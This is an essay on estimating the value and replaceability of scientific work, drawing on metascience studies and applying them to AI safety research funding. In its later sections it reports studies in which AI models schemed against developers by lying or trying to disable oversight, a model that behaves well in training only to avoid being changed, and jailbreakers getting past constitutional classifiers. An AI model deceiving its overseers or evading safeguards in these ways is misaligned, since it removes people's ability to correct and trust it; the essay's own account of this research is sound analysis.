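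Even a perfectly fair evaluator can put less prominent work at a disadvantage. Heesen and Romeijn (2019) prove this for journal editors in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*. One possible reason is that evaluators know less about unfamiliar work. Suppose two research areas have equally good applicants, with quality following a bell curve, and a funder supports only those whose expected quality would put them in the top tenth. The funder's assessments correlate with true quality at 0.9 in the area it knows well and at 0.5 in the other. A careful funder gives less weight to unclear evidence, so its estimates for the unfamiliar area stay closer to the average. It will fund about 8% of applicants in the familiar area and 0.5% in the other. It could narrow the gap by paying an expert in the unfamiliar area to assess the proposals.

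### Counting the same evidence three times

A paper's citations, its author's reputation and the author's grants can depend on one another. People may know the author because the paper is widely cited, and funders may have given the grants because they knew the author. Another funder who sees all three may mistake them for separate pieces of evidence that the paper mattered.

Suppose a funder looks back at 1,000 papers, of which 100 mattered, and each of these three signs is present for 60% of the papers that mattered and 20% of the rest. These numbers are invented. If the signs were independent, about 22 of the papers that mattered would have all three (100 × 0.6³), and so would about 7 of the others (900 × 0.2³). A paper with all three signs would then have a 75% chance of being one that mattered.

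Now suppose that most authors of highly cited papers become well known, and that most well-known authors win grants, whether or not the paper mattered:

| What the funder knows | Papers that mattered | Other papers | Chance that the paper mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Many citations | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Many citations and a well-known author | 54 | 135 | 29% |
| Many citations, a well-known author and grants | 48 | 108 | 31% |

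The correct answer is now 31%, only slightly more than the 25% from citations alone. A funder who treats the signs as independent will be more than twice as confident as they should be.

To avoid this, the funder should ask how much each new sign adds to what is already known. A well-known author is three times as common among papers that mattered as among the rest. But among highly cited papers, the ratio is only 1.2, because 90% of those that mattered and 75% of the others have a well-known author. A test by people who don't depend on the author's reputation adds far more. Suppose another team reruns the main experiment, and success is three times as likely if the paper mattered, regardless of its other signs. A successful rerun then raises the chance that the paper mattered from 31% to 57%.

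A paper's citations also depend partly on the prestige of its journal. Healy (2009), in *The Impact Factor's Matthew Effect*, quotes a study of identical papers published in two different journals. On average, the copy in the journal with the higher citation rate received about twice as many citations as the other. Anyone who gives a paper credit for both its journal and its citations is therefore partly counting the journal twice. The same caution applies to a topic's growth after a prize and to a second grant from a funder impressed by the first.

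### Status within AI safety

No published experiment seems to have measured how much an author's standing affects the reception of AI safety research. Nobody appears to have shown readers the same safety paper under different names, or to have published a comparison of applicants who narrowly won funding from the field's main funders with those who narrowly missed it.

The closest evidence comes from computer science. *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment at a computing conference in which some reviewers could see who wrote each paper and others couldn't. Reviewers who could see the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from top universities and companies. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers wrote a smaller share of the papers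 at conferences where reviewers see names. Those conferences may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The leading machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, although a reviewer may already have seen the preprint. But readers of most safety research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum see the author's name and the post's score, and the score helps determine how prominently the site displays the post. This resembles the second music experiment, in which listing songs by popularity made success more unequal and less predictable.

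Some people in the field worry about a similar loop in the research itself. If work counts as good when high-status researchers approve of it, and people gain status by doing work that counts as good, a mistaken idea of good research could last a long time. This is plausible, especially for theoretical work that nobody can test yet, but the only evidence is personal impressions. The field is also small enough that many researchers know each other's work at first hand, which should make them rely less on reputation.

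Concentrated funding could make an early rejection more harmful in AI safety than it was in the replication. A biologist turned down by one funder can usually apply to several others, but a safety researcher has fewer options and may take a job in capabilities research instead. Funders could find out how often this happens by following up with everyone who narrowly missed a grant, including those who never applied again.

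LessWrong could measure the effect of names and scores on voting more easily by hiding both from a random half of readers during a post's first day and comparing how the two halves voted.

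## Estimating when someone else would have done the work

Citations, prizes and reputation don't show how soon other people would have produced a result. That depends on r, the yearly rate at which others would have found it.

The clearest evidence about r is a second team that found the same thing independently. Without one, a funder can look at how often duplicate discoveries occur, what happens to a field when its leading scientist dies, or, as a last resort, how a topic grew compared with related topics.

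### Discoveries made more than once

Merton called a discovery a multiple if more than one person or team made it independently, and a singleton if only one did. In 1961 he hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a philosopher's blog post.

One of his examples, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries independently.

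Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, suggested that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. On this view, a discovery made only once (a "singleton") would usually have been made independently by others too (a "multiple") if they hadn't heard the news and stopped. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton also pointed to scientists' concern for priority, which makes most sense if they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon.

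Lists of multiples can't show that most discoveries are multiples. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in 1922, Merton had 264, and the psychologist Dean Simonton reached 1,434 after a decade of searching. Historians notice when two people claim the same discovery, often because they argue about it, but nobody keeps a matching list of discoveries made once. Merton's hypothesis is also hard to refute, because he could say of any singleton that others were working towards it and stopped when the first result came out.

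Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test the idea without a hand-picked list. They took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a high "disruption index", meaning that later authors tended to cite the paper but not its sources. They treated papers that had displaced the same source as versions of one breakthrough, and concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples. But two papers can build on the same source and discover different things, and the second team may have read the first team's paper. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects inferring breakthroughs from citation patterns at all.

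*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) describes a more convincing automatic search. It looks for pairs of papers that other authors often cite together in the same brackets, which suggests that those authors see them as reporting the same finding. According to the economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, the search found 10,927 pairs in a database of medical and life-science papers, and journals had often published the two papers back to back. The search misses duplicates that nobody published or that few people cited, so it can't show how common duplicates are.

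Paired papers are better for studying what happens to the same discovery when different teams make it. Bikard and Marx used them in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry* to show that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic discoveries made far from where companies in that field do research. A rival team might therefore have found a safety method just as early without any company using it. In that case, the first team made more difference than the date of the rival's paper suggests.

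### How common duplicates are

Clancy collects several estimates based on all projects, not just famous ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten to a project was about 2.5%. A count of protein structures gives 2.9%, while disputes between American patent applicants suggest a rate of about 0.02%.

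If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54% to 67%. Clancy thinks that most papers are this hard to replace, but that ideas people expect to be important attract far more competition. At 10% a year, which is an r of about 0.1, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within twenty years drops to 12%. The discoveries that others are least likely to make are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

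These rates may be too low, because people avoid projects they know others are working on and drop them when a rival publishes. Periods when scientists couldn't share news give a partial check. During the First World War, the titles of papers by scientists on opposite sides grew less alike each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. So capable people can miss a useful result for decades, though these cases don't show how often they miss an important one.

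### Races to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biology, where they could see rivals who never published. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database. The database keeps a deposit secret until the paper appears, or for a year if there is no paper. If a team deposits a structure before a rival's version becomes public, the two teams must have been racing to solve it independently. Hill and Stein identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

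Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years than the papers that beat them, or 44% of the pair's total. Structural biologists in a survey had expected a loss of 59%. Most of the citation gap arose because the second papers appeared in less prestigious journals, and between papers in the same journal it was only 4%. Papers released within a month of each other did equally well, while second papers released eight months later lost about half their citations.

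In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine released the structure of an enzyme complex nine weeks before a team at Leiden University released an essentially identical one. Over five years, the Irvine paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39. Biologists would have waited nine more weeks for the structure without the Irvine team, but the Leiden team's work did not change when they got it.

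The first team gets little extra credit for being weeks ahead, which is fairer than the priority rule implies. But both teams get substantial credit for a result that would have appeared anyway. A funder that supported both and added up their citations would greatly overstate the difference its money made.

Some losing teams learned of the winner's result early enough to change their plans. Teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure spent 1.4 years longer on the project than teams that had already deposited one. They tended to study more proteins and to write more about how the proteins work, building on the winner's result instead of repeating it.

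Duplicate work is easy to recognise for protein structures, which have one right answer, but harder for safety methods, because two methods may solve the same problem in different ways. Competition also varies within a field. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2024) argues that the most promising projects attract the most rivals, and that the resulting rush lowers the quality of the work. If so, a slightly later paper might have been better.

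### When a leading scientist dies

An unexpected death shows what happens to a field when one person stops contributing. In 2010, Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues published a study of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early. After a scientist's death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. The loss was concentrated among co-authors who worked on similar ideas, which suggests that they had relied more on the scientist's thinking than on the scientist's connections.

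A larger 2019 study by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin covered 452 scientists who died early. It compared their narrow research areas with similar areas whose leaders were still alive. The dead scientists' collaborators published much less in those areas, but everyone else published about 8% more. Much of the increase came from people who hadn't worked in the area before. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

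The newcomers kept these areas productive, but they didn't simply write the papers that the dead scientists would have written, so the studies can't give a value of r for any particular result. They show that a prominent researcher can keep other good work out of a field, perhaps without meaning to. To estimate what such a person adds, a funder must subtract the work that outsiders would have done without them.

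### Comparing a topic with its neighbours

Ochiai and Matsuo (2025) propose a statistical method for estimating the impact of whole research topics in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*. They started with 318,061 papers from AI conferences and related venues, and used automatic labels to separate papers on a topic from the rest. They then linked both groups to the papers they cited, counted publications and citations in each branch of AI, and compared the counts from the years before and after a key event.

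This last step is called difference-in-differences. If the topic's count changes from A₁ to A₂ and the comparison group's from B₁ to B₂, the estimated effect is (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁). Ochiai and Matsuo also used a version based on proportional growth. They dated interpretability's breakthrough to 2016 and deep learning's to 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By their measure, deep learning had 3.1 times the impact of interpretability.

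The method assumes that, without the event, both groups would have followed parallel trends. Suppose the number of papers on a topic was already growing by 30% a year before the event. At that rate, it would have reached 3.7 times its original size in five years anyway. If it quadrupled while the number of other papers grew by half, comparing the two groups would greatly overstate the event's effect. Ochiai and Matsuo found that the trends before 2012 weren't parallel in most branches of AI, so their figures for deep learning are weak evidence.

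Researchers who take up a new topic also leave other topics, which shrinks the comparison group and exaggerates the effect. Even a perfect estimate would show only how the topic's rise affected publications, not whether someone else would have started the same rise a year later, which is what a funder needs to know.

### Would interpretability have grown anyway?

People disagree about how much interpretability research owes to the AI safety community. Sceptics argue that companies would have paid for it anyway, because customers don't want to depend on a system that nobody can explain. European data protection law adds to the pressure on companies by giving people rights over automated decisions. Academics also developed popular tools without prompting from the safety community, including LIME, a 2016 method for explaining a model's individual predictions.

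The other side replies that most of these tools instead offer a plausible explanation of a decision after the fact, often to win users' trust. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave similar pictures even after they had scrambled the model's learned weights, so those methods can't have been revealing much about what the model had learned. Chris Olah's team at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic, took a different approach called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace how the parts of a network work together.

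If customer demand were enough to produce interpretability research, most companies selling AI should be publishing it. In a rough count of recent citations to companies' interpretability papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of other companies, which is evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Many of Anthropic's founders had ties to the safety community, so its spending can't show what a company without those ties would have done.

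The estimate depends on whether we imagine removing one team or the whole safety community. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal numbers into features, are an example. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted a paper applying them to language models in September 2023, and Anthropic published similar results about three weeks later, so neither paper alone can have made the method arrive much sooner. But both teams had links to the safety community, and some of the ideas had been public since the previous year, so the overlap doesn't show that people outside that community would have done the same work.

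An outside team had come close in 2021, when Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, used a related technique on a language model, but few people followed it up. The safety community may have contributed mainly by seeing why the technique mattered and putting many people to work on it. This probably brought mechanistic interpretability forward by some years but made much less difference to explanation tools in general.

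Gavin Leech argued in 2020 that academics outside the community contribute far more to safety than its members assume. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and that some of their research, such as work on reliability, would help with safety. He counted this research as 80% less useful than work aimed directly at safety, but still concluded that its total contribution was at least comparable to the community's own.

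One safety researcher replied that the discount should be much larger, because the central problems need people deliberately trying to solve them. If 2% of the work of 90,000 academics were relevant, it would equal the work of 1,800 full-time researchers. An 80% discount would leave the equivalent of 360, and a 98% discount would leave 36, a tenth as many. For comparison, Leech knew of 37 full-time safety researchers among people who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum.

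A single discount also hides differences between topics. Thousands of academics wanted more reliable image classifiers for reasons other than AI safety, so they might have found a way to make them. Far fewer would have designed safeguards against a model that deliberately deceives its developers.

### A checklist for estimating r

No formula produces r from the historical record, but five kinds of evidence can narrow the range:

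| Evidence | Suggests a high r | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rival teams at the time | Several groups had drafts, talks or grants on the same problem | Companies may have had secret projects |
| Commercial incentive | The result saves money or improves a product | Companies might have settled for a substitute that does less for safety |
| Prerequisites | A necessary model, dataset or tool had only just become available | The missing piece may have been an idea, not a tool |
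| Near-duplicates within a year | Another team did much the same thing independently | The second team may have heard about the first in private |
| Experts' surprise | Specialists had expected somebody to succeed soon | People remember their past expectations wrongly |

Records from before the result are the best protection against faulty memories. Grant applications show who planned to work on the problem, and reviewers' reports show whether they thought it would work. The age of the necessary tools is also evidence. If they had been available for ten years and nobody had used them this way, r was probably low.

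A duplicate is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose r, the expected number of independent duplicates per year, is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, and rivals hear about a new result within three months and then stop. Even if r is 1, there is a 78% chance that no duplicate will appear in that time. Seeing none raises the chance that nobody else would have had the result within five years from 31% to only 35%. If an independent duplicate appears after three months, the first team's lead was three months, and the funder hardly needs to estimate r.

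In the invented example of the 2022 paper on detecting false statements, which has 400 citations, two other groups were working on related methods, companies wanted more truthful models, and the models the paper needed had become public a year earlier. However, no duplicate appeared, and two of the five specialists the funder consulted had doubted in writing that the method would work. The funder might then put a 50% chance on r being 1, 30% on 0.3 and 20% on 0.1.

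With those odds, there is a 40% chance that nobody else would have had the method within two years, and a 19% chance that nobody else would have had it within five. Almost two thirds of the 19% comes from the possibility that r was 0.1. The funder should now test that possibility, for example by asking the two other groups what they had planned to try next.

### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

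In April 2024, John Wentworth asked LessWrong's users for examples of discoveries that nobody else was close to making, the opposite of multiples. He reasoned in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* that researchers who want to make a difference should learn from such cases. The answers included general relativity, Charles Goodyear's method of hardening rubber, and Barbara McClintock's discovery in the 1940s that some genes move around.

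In many of these cases, few people were working on the problem, because it seemed unimportant or because the accepted theory led researchers to look for answers elsewhere. Most geneticists dismissed McClintock's interpretation for years. She could continue because the Carnegie Institution gave her a permanent post that didn't depend on other scientists' approval. The person who suggested her example admitted that many neglected mavericks are wrong, so a funder can't find researchers like McClintock just by backing unpopular ideas.

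Some of the examples are doubtful. Einstein thought that special relativity, unlike the general theory, was ripe for discovery in 1905. Thomas Hancock patented hardened rubber in Britain before Goodyear did, though he had examined samples of Goodyear's rubber. One contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* pointed out that it is hard to confirm that nobody else was close to a discovery unless it was neglected for a long time. But a discovery neglected that long, like Mendel's, may have made little difference.

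Parts of the same advance can also differ in how soon someone else would have done them. Osamu Shimomura found green fluorescent protein in the 1960s while studying why a jellyfish glows, and hardly anyone else was looking. Decades later, several laboratories tried using the protein at about the same time to see proteins inside living cells. Somebody would probably have developed this use soon anyway, but it depended on Shimomura's discovery.

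One answer from AI safety was logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in 2016. The contributor who suggested it knew of nobody else who had been close to finding it. But a low r doesn't by itself make the result valuable. The algorithm is far too slow to run in practice, so the result's value depends on whether other researchers can turn the theory into something people use.

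## Following results into use, and finding work that left little record

An evaluator can investigate whether people use a result by starting from a practice, such as a test that companies run before releasing a model, and working backwards to the research behind it. They can also start from a paper and trace it forwards to its users. Working backwards can turn up contributions that nobody cited, but because it starts from successes, it can't show how often research goes unused. Tracing papers forwards does include the failures, though it's easy to lose track of a result that reached its users through several intermediaries.

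### How two studies reached opposite answers

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to find out what research had contributed to its weapons. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of specialists examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft. They looked for technology that each system's predecessor had lacked, traced it back to "events" in which somebody had a new idea and first tested it, and documented 710 of these events.

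Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that nearly 95% of the events were responses to a recognised defence need. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research meant to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned the IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The report traced the histories of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. About 70% of the events in these histories were research done without any particular use in mind.

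Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. Hindsight counted only work done after 1945, while TRACES went back to the 1850s. In TRACES, 70% of the undirected research happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the research aimed at a particular use. Sherwin and Isenson knew their window was short, and wrote that their results didn't call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They also wrote that undirected science mostly reaches engineers through textbooks, handbooks and university courses.

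The counting rules also differed. Hindsight gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a better torpedo part. TRACES let each team classify events by its own judgement and stopped counting when the innovation first appeared, so it left out later engineering. The results of both studies favoured the kind of research their sponsor paid for. Anyone tracing safety research should fix the time window and the counting rules before seeing the results.

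Neither study estimated counterfactual value. Between 1945 and 1963, the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. If that money had all been equally useful for weapons, nearly 40% of the events would have come from the $6 billion. The department instead traced 95% of the knowledge to research it had funded directly or indirectly. So defence money paid for most of the research that weapons used, but somebody else might have paid for some of it if the department had not.

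Two less famous findings from Hindsight are more relevant to judging recognition. A significant number of the important scientific contributions came from people whom the experts of the day didn't recognise as leaders. In a sample of these cases, the investigators found a common pattern in which colleagues knew about the work but disagreed about the merit of the approach, and the researcher then moved away and found new funding. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs several sources of money. AI safety fits that advice badly, because one funder provides more than half of its philanthropic funding.

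The investigators also failed to put a value on each piece of research, which was one of their main aims. An improved weapon usually combined a hundred or more modest advances that were worth more together than separately, and most advances went into several weapons. Shapley values address this problem, but nobody can calculate them without knowing what each subset of a hundred advances would have achieved.

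*Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) drew on a partial repeat of the project. The repeat covered the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and two missiles and, like the original, started from weapons that had worked.

### Tracing medical advances

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps carried out the best-known medical study of this kind in 1976. They had physicians vote on the most important advances in heart and lung medicine, then picked out the key articles behind the top ten. According to *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), which re-examined the study, Comroe and Dripps found that 41% of the essential articles reported work that had no clinical aim at the time, and 62% of the key articles reported basic research. People who wanted more money for basic research cited these figures for decades.

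The medical editor Richard Smith called the study "unscientific", partly because Comroe and Dripps hadn't explained how they combined the votes. Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010) accepts that details are missing but argues that other researchers could fill them in reasonably and repeat the work. Grant and colleagues instead followed chains of citations on the care of newborn babies and put the share of basic research at between 2% and 21%. This doesn't prove the 62% wrong, since newborn care may depend less on basic research. But a figure that can fall by two thirds or more when the method and topic change is too unstable to guide a budget.

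Tracing promising research forward from publication gives a less favourable picture than tracing successes back to their origins. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 articles, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, whose authors clearly said that their findings could lead to a treatment or a way to prevent disease. About 20 years later, 27 of the findings had led to a randomised trial and five to a licensed treatment, but only one of those treatments was widely used. An evaluator who had started with that treatment would have found the excellent paper behind it but missed the other 100.

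### Academic success and wider benefit

Project Retrosight, led by the research institute RAND Europe, combined the two approaches by drawing a sample of grants before studying what they had achieved. In *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*, Wooding, Hanney and colleagues (2014) started with 1,347 grants for heart and stroke research that funders in Australia, Canada and the UK had awarded between 1989 and 1993. They selected 29 for detailed case studies, deliberately including both basic and clinical projects, with both high and low expected impact. They interviewed the lead researchers and some of the people who had used the work, and outside experts reviewed each case.

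A panel of nine then rated every project from 0 to 9 on five kinds of benefit: knowledge, training and future research, influence on policy or products, health, and the economy. All 29 projects had produced some knowledge, 23 had informed a policy or product, and 19 had contributed to better health.

Wooding and colleagues found no correlation between a project's contribution to knowledge and its impact beyond academia. Basic research did better on academic measures and clinical research did better on policy and health. One Canadian project on blood vessels in rats with high blood pressure produced 16 articles with 849 citations. A British project analysed what happened when Scotland put automatic defibrillators in all its ambulances, and its results influenced ambulance services in Scotland and England. Clinical researchers who had thought in advance about how their findings might reach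 patients tended to have more impact beyond academia.

With only 29 projects, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily look like no correlation. The sample was also less random than intended, because some researchers declined to take part and the team had to find replacements. Retrosight therefore gives funders reason to doubt a strong link between academic and wider impact, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

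Britain has since collected thousands of similar accounts through the Research Excellence Framework, which helps decide how much public money each university receives. Universities submit short case studies of research that benefited people outside academia, and panels grade them on how far the benefit reached and how much it mattered. These grades made up 20% of the overall result in 2014 and 25% in 2021. In 2017, James Ravenscroft and colleagues linked the 2014 case studies to the papers behind them and found that citation measures didn't correlate well with the impact grades.

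Universities choose which cases to submit, and the underlying research must meet a quality threshold, so the comparison leaves out most weak research and most research that had no effect. This may be why citations did so much worse here than in the patent study, which covered millions of papers, including many that hardly anyone had noticed.

### Where the use of safety research is on record

A safety result can be used in company documents, government tests or laws without gaining a citation. When a company releases a new AI model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and the tests it went through. Several companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Governments test some models through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation,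 and new laws in California and the European Union impose duties on the largest developers.

A mention in one of these documents usually shows that someone used a result. Showing that the result changed a decision is harder, and showing that the change made anything safer is harder still. The following cases, all from 2025, vary widely in how strongly they support claims of use, changed decisions or improved safety.

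In December 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research published tests of whether models would scheme against their developers. They gave a model a goal, let it discover that its developers wanted something else, and watched whether it tried to disable oversight or lie. Five of the six models did so in at least one test. Five months later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's assessment of an early version of that model. Apollo had found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company.

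This is solid evidence of use. It is less clear whether Apollo's advice changed Anthropic's decision, because the company was still training the model. Anthropic reported that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions and that later training had largely fixed this. It might have done the same training without the advice. The system card also brought scheming to the attention of people who would never read a technical paper, which may have been the test's largest effect.

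The second case is constitutional classifiers, a safeguard that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described in January 2025. They wrote rules about which content to allow, had a language model generate examples, and used the examples to train filters that check what users ask and what the main model answers. In their automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get dangerous information from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge the following month, four participants still got past all eight levels.

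In May 2025 Anthropic used filters of this kind to protect Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The company's own policy didn't allow it to release such a model without stronger safeguards, so the research probably contributed to the decision to release it. The filters almost certainly made people safer than an unprotected release would have, but they may not have made them safer than a delay would have. Two months later OpenAI described a two-stage filter for biological risks in its ChatGPT agent, which suggests that Anthropic's research was fairly replaceable.

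The third case went from a proposal to a law. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, published the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company names the dangerous abilities that would require it to add protections or pause. Anthropic adopted one the same month, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies. In September 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Public records cover each step but not how the steps were connected. California's legislators also had an expert report and other proposals to draw on, and nobody has shown that companies behave more safely because they must publish a framework they wrote themselves.

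Government testing provides the clearest example of a changed decision. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Without the testing, OpenAI is unlikely to have fixed the flaws when it did, though it might have found them itself before anyone exploited them.

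An evaluator can put rough probabilities on each step. Suppose a company certainly used a test, the result had a 20% chance of changing its release decision, and such a change had a 70% chance of making people safer. The test then had a 14% chance of improving safety by this route, before considering whether another team would have supplied it. Counting the company's mention of the test as full success would overstate the test's expected value by a factor of about seven.

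### Problems that leaders can already see

Official documents mostly cover problems that company leaders and governments have already noticed. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that work on those problems may be the least valuable kind. Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, calls a problem legible if leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or falls into a common blind spot. Getting AI models to refuse to help terrorists is a legible problem for most AI companies.

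Dai reasons that leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while they can see that a problem remains open. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward, which leaves less time to solve the illegible problems that leaders won't wait for. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has little value or even does harm, at least for someone concerned with human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Work on illegible problems doesn't bring the release forward in this way, and he considers making such a problem highly legible almost as good as solving it.

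The first premise carries most of the weight, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers solve a hidden problem at a constant rate of 0.1 per year. Without extra work, they will solve a visible problem in year six, and with extra work they will solve it in year four:

| What the company does | Without the extra work | With the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Waits until the visible problem is solved | Releases in year six, with a 45% chance that the hidden problem is solved | Releases in year four, with a 33% chance |
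| Releases in year four regardless | 33% chance, with the visible problem still open | 33% chance, with the visible problem solved |

In the first row, the extra work lowers the chance that the system is safe. In the second, it is pure gain.

Several people who replied to Dai doubted that companies would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another discussed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, which had prompted Dai's argument. This commenter argued that without Carlsmith's help, the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse, and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

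Dai answered that his argument still works if "legible" problems are replaced by problems that are actually likely to delay a release. This version is better, but its conclusion is much narrower. Anthropic's policy made the release of Claude Opus 4 depend on stronger safeguards, so the argument still applies to research on those safeguards. Solving a flaw that everyone can see could be very worthwhile, though, because the argument no longer applies if no company would delay a release to fix it.

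There are other reasons to work on legible problems. Dai himself gives a version of Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve a legible problem first to gain the knowledge and skills for a less legible one. One commenter argued that safety work is most productive shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate a problem in real models and test solutions on it. By then, the problem will usually be legible too. Another commenter, who mostly sided with Dai, found similar reasoning in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. This commenter suggested that many safety researchers might disagree with Dai because they expect problems that only they see today to become obvious to everyone as AI improves. In that case, it matters more to have solutions ready by the time companies want them.

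Unlike solving a visible problem, revealing a hidden one adds a reason to wait. This may achieve little if leaders would go ahead anyway. One commenter expected competitive pressure to push companies into releasing a system even after someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. But a visible problem attracts researchers and gives governments something to regulate even if the company won't act.

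Dai notes that direct work on a problem can quickly go from helpful to harmful once the problem becomes legible, if other problems are still illegible. On his view, a researcher's first paper on a danger could be very valuable and a better-cited follow-up could do harm.

Tracing can find successful work of this kind if the evaluator goes back far enough. Someone who asks why scheming appears in system cards will soon reach Apollo's tests. But Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how a model might behave well in training only to avoid being changed, and others had discussed similar dangers before them. An evaluator who goes back only a couple of years will, like Hindsight, give most of the credit to whoever built the first working test. The evaluator should ask the people who added the topic to a company's tests where they first came across it.

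### Credit for steps not taken

Some of the most useful decisions in AI safety may be not to publish. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, argued in 2026 that researchers get almost no credit for these decisions. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how language models were held back by having nowhere to write down their intermediate thoughts, and how software built around a model could help it carry out tasks. The group saw both ideas as easy ways to make AI more capable, so it didn't write them up and worked on other theory instead. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued them, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and more famous. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and getting funding, though its funding has increased since the start of 2026.

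Even if his account is accurate, this restraint probably made little difference. Maxwell Nye and colleagues published a paper on giving language models a "scratchpad" in 2021, and AutoGPT, a popular program that lets a language model plan and carry out tasks, appeared in March 2023. If other people would independently publish an idea four times a year on average, keeping quiet delays it by an average of three months. Withholding an idea that nobody else is close to could matter far more, but the researcher would then find it harder to prove the idea was any good.

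One person replied that anyone can claim not to have done something. Another suggested that researchers could publish a hash of each dangerous idea (a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it) and release the text once somebody else had published the idea. This would prove who had the idea and when. But someone who had considered doing this objected that showing the idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, too much work for a project the researcher doesn't intend to pursue. A hash also can't prove that the researcher held back out of concern for safety.

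Keeping a record of harm is easier in practice. A funder can see that a team published a method, check whether other people used it to make AI more capable, and estimate how much sooner they got it. A critic in the same discussion compared this to taxing pollution and called for numbers to replace vague impressions. Counting harm against researchers would indirectly reward restraint, because those who held back would no longer look worse than those who published. As with any other credit, funders would also need to estimate how replaceable the work was, or they would punish people for ideas that a dozen others were about to announce.

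Some restraint does leave evidence. A researcher who turns down a job at an AI company may have the written offer, and a team that cancels a paper may have dated drafts and emails explaining why. A witness can confirm a refusal, as happened with Vasili Arkhipov, whose family received the first Future of Life Award. Kulveit made his argument in reply to an essay. The essayist answered that communities that give credit for restraint will achieve far more in the long run, and that it is fine for them to stay small and leave out people who can't keep making the sacrifice.

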